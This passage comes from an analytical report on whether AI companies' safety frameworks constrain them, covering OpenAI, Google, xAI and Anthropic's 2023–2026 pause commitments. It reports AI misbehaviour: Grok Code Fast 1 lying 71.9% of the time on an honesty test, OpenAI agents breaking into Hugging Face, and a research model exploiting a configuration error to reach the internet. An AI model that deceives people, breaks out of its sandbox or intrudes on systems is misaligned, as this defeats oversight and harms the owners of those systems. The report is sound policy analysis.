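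OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof to the same model. It added safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but left them out for autonomy because its tests, which were only indirect, had not produced a positive result. Equal caution would have required much stronger evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI writes in the card's introduction that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That could describe much less autonomy than OpenAI had in mind, but it makes it harder to assume that the model lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project made a similar point, noting that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

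Whichever reading is right, OpenAI could have settled the question before the launch. When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, it promised "clearer operational guidance" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It then had nearly ten months to fix any wording it thought unclear, but instead published its interpretation along with the model that depended on it.

A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI gave no model that rating until Astra in September. The critics may have been right about the model, but they had only public information, and OpenAI decided when to apply the rating.

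### Did Google test its Deep Think update?

Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any.

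According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so that model's evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations and that these had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which is much like a system card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited the old model's safety tests.

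The Midas Project's inference is plausible, but the test scores don't prove it. A reasoning mode can raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each problem. Gallagher compares Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than with the previous version of Deep Think, so some of the gain may come from the mode.

Google's first reply is weak even if Deep Think did run on the old model. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on whether performance has materially increased, not on whether the underlying model is new, and a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase. Google's second reply is much stronger. The quoted rule requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them, so Google may have complied if it ran additional evaluations before the launch.

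The accusation therefore rests mainly on Google's lack of openness. Google says it ran the evaluations, but outsiders don't know which dangers it tested for, what results it got or whether anyone considered delaying the launch. They can't fairly conclude that Google broke its rule, though Google would have to release more information to show that it followed it.

### Did xAI break its own honesty limit?

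xAI wrote a much clearer rule. According to Gallagher, the company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version that August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. The August version set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, xAI could not deploy it.

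One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI defended the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

This view has some merit, because MASK measures what a model tells people when it has a reason to mislead them, and a programmer may care more about whether the code works. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it carries out tasks than when it answers questions. A coding model that falsely reports that it has run a test or removed a security flaw could do real damage. If xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could also have said so in the rule, which was only a week old, since it must have known that the launch was close.

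Of the three disputed releases, this one looks most like a plain breach. The limit was a number, the score was well above it, and xAI argued only about which models the rule covered. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index also found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding.

xAI's next steps are harder to interpret. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. (Gallagher calls this the model's honesty rate, but it makes sense only as the rate of lying.) xAI may have trained the model to be more honest because of the rule, in which case the rule constrained it. It may instead have trained the model to do well on this one test, or the result may have been luck. An outsider could learn more by giving both models a different honesty test that xAI had not used. If Grok 4.1 Thinking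 lied much less often than Grok Code Fast 1 on that test too, the improvement would probably be real; if the two lied about equally often, the 49% would mean very little.

### Why compliance is a poor measure of constraint

A company could have earned all 30 points in the White House audit without delaying a launch. Researchers could better estimate the pledge's effect by scoring both signatories and similar companies that never signed at two dates. In a hypothetical example, signatories could document 30% of the indicators just before they signed and 53% at the end of 2024, while the other companies went from 20% to 35%. Signatories would have improved by 23 percentage points and the others by 15, so signing might explain at most about 8 points of the gain. Even that difference could partly reflect which companies chose to sign. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once and included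 none that hadn't signed, so their figures don't allow this comparison.

Critics went looking for the disputed releases, which is a different weakness in the evidence. The Midas Project tracks violations, but nobody keeps a matching list of launches that a company delayed or changed to follow its framework. The three disputes involving the leading developers could therefore be most of the hard cases or a small fraction.

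OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex also shows that a company can follow one part of a framework while arguing that it need not follow another. OpenAI gave the model a High rating on uncertain evidence, then restricted some abilities to trusted users and diverted some requests to a weaker model. Those steps had some downside for OpenAI, though it expected to divert only a very small share of traffic. The framework may have constrained the company here, if it would not have taken those steps anyway.

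Counting violations also favours companies that write vague rules, or none. The Midas Project could compare the model's score with xAI's framework because xAI had put a number in it. The easiest way for a company to avoid accusations would therefore be to remove the numbers from its framework, which would make its record look better without making its models any safer.

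## Why did companies withdraw or soften their promises to pause?

A company that finds a rule inconvenient can also rewrite its whole framework. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its policy, to stop training or releasing models whenever the right safeguards weren't ready. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them. Anthropic's case is unusually good evidence of why a company gives up a promise like this, because Anthropic explained its decision at length and its staff and critics then argued about it in public.

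### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its latest model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic had to adopt certain security measures before training a level 3 model, and further protections against misuse before releasing one. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet these requirements.

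If a test during training suggested that a model was close to level 3 and the security measures weren't ready, staff had to stop and investigate. They could resume if the test turned out to be overcautious, but otherwise they had to wait for the measures. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

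Anthropic left itself a narrow exception. It could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition didn't count, and in a footnote Anthropic ruled out using the danger from other companies' language models to excuse the same danger from its own, because that could start a race to the bottom.

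Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, says the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's board could still approve changes to any part of the policy, so the commitment was always revocable, although the company told readers to expect mostly "incremental" changes.

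### How the promise softened before 2026

Anthropic widened the escape clause in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Under a footnote in version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act. The clause was very close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

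Version 2.1 also put other steps ahead of a pause. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would first try temporary substitutes, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. It would withdraw the model or delete the weights only if those failed. It still promised to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

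Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before training a level 3 model. It had dropped this promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, found that the policy by then described level 4 abilities in general terms but contained no such tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main list of changes didn't mention the removal, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

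The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that changes had to go through a defined process. The process does make changes somewhat harder, but everyone who can vote on them works for Anthropic or sits on its board.

### The old and new wording

| | September 2023 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Try temporary measures, then withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models | No general duty to pause |
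| If rivals are careless | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Protections for much more dangerous models | Anthropic will define them one level ahead and meet them | Anthropic must meet them, though most remain undefined | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances so the company can afford one | Rehearse one and warn staff that it could happen | No specific duty |

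The February 2026 version did not lower any of Anthropic's existing protections. Anthropic still promised to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what Claude will answer, whatever its rivals did. But the new version weakened its promises about future models. For instance, security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state became an "industry-wide recommendation".

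According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says the biggest change in that version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

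### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments about competitors, covering three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
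- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

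Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because of the danger of a close race in which one serious rival is careless, but neither of its duties to delay covers that case. One duty applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and a single careless company releases it from the other, which is to match careful rivals. Even when a duty might apply, Anthropic has to judge what its rivals are doing, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. Karnofsky himself thinks this part of the policy has little upside or downside and mainly signals the company's intentions.

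The duty to copy rivals' better safeguards could be more useful in practice, since it applies to any model and doesn't depend on who is ahead. GovAI welcomes it as support for a race to the top. It is also the least demanding of the three, because Anthropic can ignore any safeguard that would burden it more than it burdened the rival.

OpenAI added its own competitor clause on 15 April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions. It must:

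1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Larkfield, the invented company, could use such a clause to get round its rule that a filter must stop 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops only 50%. Larkfield confirms this, announces that it now requires only 80%, and launches on 1 March. It argues that anyone who wants a weapon will use the rival's model, so its own launch adds little danger.

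That may well be true of Larkfield alone, but a third company can now make the same argument about the other two, and a fourth about all three. If attackers need several attempts, or if different models are good at different steps, the combined danger may grow even though each company correctly judges its own share to be small. OpenAI's fourth condition at least stops a company from dropping to the level of the rival it cites, whereas a company with Larkfield's rule could still go as low as 51%.

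OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause that lets it lower its requirements, so outsiders should find out about it. It did not rely on the clause in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where it argued that it had met its requirements.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges. The promise to stop development in Meta's 2025 framework already excluded models that only match a rival's, so Meta had little need for an escape clause.

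### Anthropic's case against a lone pause

Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

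Anthropic adds that it could not meet the hardest requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became that dangerous, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to reach easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

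Karnofsky thinks a stricter policy might make sense if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power. Without that support, he fears that "overreaching" can do harm. He thinks a rule that badly hurts a company's business but adds little safety encourages staff to follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and turns people against safety work in general.

The argument about security is strong, because a company that promises to pause until it meets an impossible requirement is promising to stop indefinitely. The claim about research is weaker. In 2023 Anthropic expected to continue its safety work during a pause, using the most powerful models it had already judged safe to help protect the next ones. Its researchers would be studying outdated models if the pause lasted several years, but they might not be if it lasted only several months.

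The argument also assumes that Anthropic would stay more careful than the companies it is trying to keep up with. If it matches a careless rival's speed by skipping the same precautions, staying near the front no longer makes anyone safer. Other companies can make the same argument, because few developers believe they are less careful than their rivals.

Anthropic also gave up its promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead. It wrote in February 2026 that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in the July version.

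### The pressure to deny that a model is dangerous

Under the old policy, Anthropic decided whether its model had crossed a threshold and also faced the consequences if it had. GovAI reports that Anthropic thought this gave it a reason not to declare a crossing, which could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

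This pressure can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. Suppose Larkfield's tests leave its staff evenly split on whether a model is dangerous, and a "yes" would mean a 26-week pause costing $10 million a week, or $260 million in total. A manager who wants to avoid the pause could order another test, question whether the first was realistic, or insist that an even chance isn't proof. Each of these could be reasonable, but the manager would be much less likely to do any of them if the pause cost nothing.

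The pressure does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic says it often is. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.

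A company can relieve this pressure by making a finding of danger less burdensome, by letting someone who doesn't bear that burden make the judgement, or by acting whenever it can't rule the danger out. Anthropic had already tried the third approach. Version 2.1 required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This is why Claude Opus 4 got level 3 protections without a finding that it needed them. But those protections came at what Anthropic calls "reasonable costs", and the rule would have been much harder to follow if it had meant stopping for years.

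Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mainly made it easier for the company to admit that a model had crossed a capability threshold, by reducing what it would then have to do. Its November 2026 declaration that the automated research threshold had been crossed fits this explanation, since the declaration didn't oblige it to stop anything. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had thought a crossing plausible by mid-July, so weaker obligations may not have been enough to make Anthropic acknowledge it promptly.

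Removing the pause makes it easier for a company to admit that its model is dangerous. If the company then releases the model anyway, the public has better information but is no safer unless somebody acts on it. If Anthropic had found a suitable outside judge, it could have relieved the pressure to understate danger without removing the pause.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn", and the company has always called the policy a living document. Critics reply that its staff had described it as much firmer. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus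 tied to the mast.

Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers that quotation a bad example but accepts much of the wider complaint. He thinks the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were. He also thinks this showed poor judgement, and he includes himself among those at fault.

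Thomas also says that many staff could see discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic still included the promise to pause training in version 2.1, published in March 2025, and kept it in force until February 2026. The footnotes contained the wider escape clause, but for about a year people outside the company were relying on a commitment that staff were openly considering dropping.

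Some outsiders had made decisions because of Anthropic's commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the company and its staff used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Thomas concedes that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes the last charge, saying the company meant its example to make such rules more likely to become law.

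Several of the harshest critics think Anthropic was right to break its promise. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but wants Anthropic held to account for having adopted it. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, and credits Anthropic with "higher integrity" for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the promise later. But he writes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and believes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder.

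Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "friendly AI", goes further and says that, as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive in the future backed out when the time came, with one exception at DeepMind. Anthropic's record doesn't quite fit this. In 2023 it promised level 3 protections for a kind of model it had not yet built, and it delivered them in 2025, but it backed out of the part of its promise that would have cost far more.

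### Would a pause have persuaded anyone?

A company that gives up sales because it thinks its model is too dangerous is much more convincing than one that publishes a warning and keeps selling. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have pushed others to act together. It doesn't expect a report describing unacceptable risk to have the same effect if that report also justifies releasing the model.

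Karnofsky thinks that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argues that a company is more persuasive in proposing that everyone slow down if it has a good chance of winning the race. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance. Nobody has tested either prediction with a long pause. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. The company did announce in November 2026 that it would delay a training run by at least six weeks.

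Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could halt development, which outsiders would notice. Chris Painter of METR fears that without that possibility there will be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. This order fits the worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat, but both companies faced the same competitors, so OpenAI could have had the idea independently.

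GovAI's researchers at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but they came round to it after studying it more closely. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

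Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still promised more than it did. GovAI suggests minimum safety staffing or spending, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on. GovAI also points out that if only governments can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pressing them harder for strong regulation than it was in early 2026.

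### What the promise changed before it went

Anthropic rewrote its rule before the rule required it to pause. In the Larkfield example, a company that rewrites its rule this way releases its model on the same day as a company with no rule. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's policy would eventually force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

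The promise looks even weaker given when Anthropic withdrew it. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next major thresholds within about two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the necessary security ready by then without a pause or something close to one. Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic declared that it had met a later version of one of those thresholds, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The definition had changed by then, so the old threshold might not have applied, but keeping the promise would probably soon have required large sacrifices.

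A promise to pause can still change what a company builds, even if the company never pauses. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Claude would not have become so hard to trick into answering such questions without something very like the policy. The work needed help from people in many departments with other priorities, including engineers who had to run the filters cheaply and staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. The policy gave them all a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

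Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies and has an interest in their having worked, but he also acknowledges their drawbacks. He isn't sure that the filters deserved so much effort, and he worries that the policy's focus on preventing the theft of model weights drew attention away from more routine security. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built similar filters for biological weapons. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or they may have built such filters anyway.

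On this evidence, the promise probably constrained Anthropic to some degree. It changed the protections on the models the company released, but did not stop it from training or releasing any of them.

The threat of a pause may have helped make this work. In its statement for the British government, Anthropic said the rule gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to build the next model. That incentive depends on staff believing the company would stop, and they have now seen it change the rule instead.

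Karnofsky thinks the threat of a pause mattered less than the embarrassment of missing a public goal. He expects the goals in Anthropic's new Roadmap to work better because staff can reach them. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspiration will ever look bad enough to have the same effect. Anthropic reached its Roadmap goal on finding ways past its own filters almost three months early, which supports Karnofsky's view. A harder test would be a goal that Anthropic could meet only by delaying a model.

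## Have companies held back models or given up business for safety?

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training a model for safety reasons, the kind of sacrifice its critics doubted it would ever make. Anthropic and other companies had held back several times before. Managers can be cautious even when no rule requires it, so the table lists separately what each company held back and whether its safety framework required it.

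| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Did its safety framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Some answers about weapons | Indefinitely | Yes |
| Pentagon dispute, February 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government work | Open-ended | No, the limits were in its terms of use |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Release to the general public | No end date when announced | No |
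| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Some training and internal use | Two weeks for one part, longer for others | At least in part |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training | Until 1 October | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of training | At least six weeks | No, Anthropic calls it voluntary |

### Extra protection for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass killing. Under its policy, that doubt was enough to require level 3 protections. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the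 model's weights, so that a thief would need much longer to copy such a large file and staff would have more time to notice.

Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had published tests in which a prototype of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. The prototype also needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. If the launch version needed the same extra computing power, a service that spent $100 million a year on computing would have had to spend almost $24 million more.

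Anthropic might have built a filter without a policy, since its rivals were taking similar steps. OpenAI set out its preparations for models with dangerous biological abilities in June 2025, as it recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Google added protections to its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model that August for similar reasons. Anthropic didn't bear the extra cost alone for long. Still, it had written the rule before it had the model, and the rule required it to act on a doubt that managers could easily have dismissed. This is the clearest case of a safety framework changing a product, although the change was affordable and Anthropic still released the model.

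### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic risked far more in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

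President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Other military suppliers might also have to drop Claude as a result, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract. It sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though a company seeking an injunction has reason to stress the damage. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

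Anthropic gained some goodwill by refusing the Pentagon's wording. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days, and some of Anthropic's staff and customers no doubt approved. But the company could hardly have counted on that when it refused, and one interested only in revenue would probably have accepted the wording.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude, so Anthropic's refusal limited its own sales more than it limited the military's use of AI.

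Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. The refusal could lose it a great many customers, but it could go on training models as fast as before. If it had kept the promise to pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. That may be why Anthropic kept a limit on how customers use its models, despite heavy pressure, but gave up a limit on building them.

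### Keeping Mythos from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before models like Mythos became common. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

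This went further than anything Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4, yet its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the Mythos system card that the decision did not stem from the policy. If Anthropic's managers had chosen to sell Mythos to everyone, none of the policy's thresholds would have stopped them.

It is hard to estimate how much business Anthropic gave up by restricting access. Some commentators suspected that it lacked the computing power to offer such an expensive model to everybody, in which case it lost fewer sales than it seemed to. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, especially among the large firms that got access. Neither point shows that the safety reason was false. The commercial explanation would look stronger if Anthropic had widened access soon after obtaining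 more chips, without changing its safeguards, and the safety explanation would look stronger if it had waited for better safeguards when it already had enough chips.

Anthropic also held back a model before it had a safety framework. It had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly, by its own account, for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market. The delay may have cost Anthropic more money than any of its other acts of restraint, though nobody knew in mid-2022 how popular chatbots would become.

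### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has held back models since 2019, when it published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full version nine months later. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little business by waiting.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected the models its business depended on. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each project to decide what could safely resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release.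 Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

It's difficult to tell how much of this the Preparedness Framework caused. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The attack would have given almost any company a reason to stop, since OpenAI could expect lawsuits and its research computers were plainly not secure.

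The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework constrains OpenAI, because Astra played no part in the attack. On 7 August, the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI said it was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the new secure environments first. The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did, even if the attack made managers more willing to follow it.

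OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restrictions. Nobody outside the company knows when it would have released the model without them. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power. With demand this high, an earlier launch would have brought in money sooner, though OpenAI might also have run short of chips sooner.

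The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

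OpenAI lost research time during both pauses, though both followed security failures it would have had to repair anyway. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop training for weeks and stay in business, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused any trouble.

There is less evidence that Google DeepMind has held back models or given up business for safety. It added protections to Deep Think similar to those on Claude Opus 4, and it was cautious about releasing chatbots before ChatGPT appeared. But unlike OpenAI, it has no publicly known case of a halted training run.

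### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic's most recent steps did not follow a breach, according to its chief executive. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation to that end and announced three things that Anthropic was doing voluntarily:

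- **A delay in training.** Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **A waiting period.** As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.
- **A move of staff.** It was transferring more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

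Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. It delayed training to give staff time to protect the weights better and make the model's behaviour more reliable. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Training waits for safeguards, as it would have under the old promise to pause, but no rule obliged Anthropic to delay, and it will decide for itself when the delay ends.

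Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the company loses only the extra revenue it would have earned by releasing its next model sooner. The loss will grow if rivals release better models in the meantime.

The waiting period is unusual because it restricts what a company does with a model internally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards preventing "full recursive self-improvement", in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic will have to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company that wanted to avoid the wait could describe a new model as a minor update.

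The transferred employees came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, which Rojas describes as the teams dedicated to pushing the frontier. Experienced people in these fields are scarce, so moving them is a real sacrifice however one counts the weeks. Anthropic could quietly reverse the transfer, though, so its value depends partly on whether those people are still doing safety work a year from now.

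### How much did these steps slow dangerous AI?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
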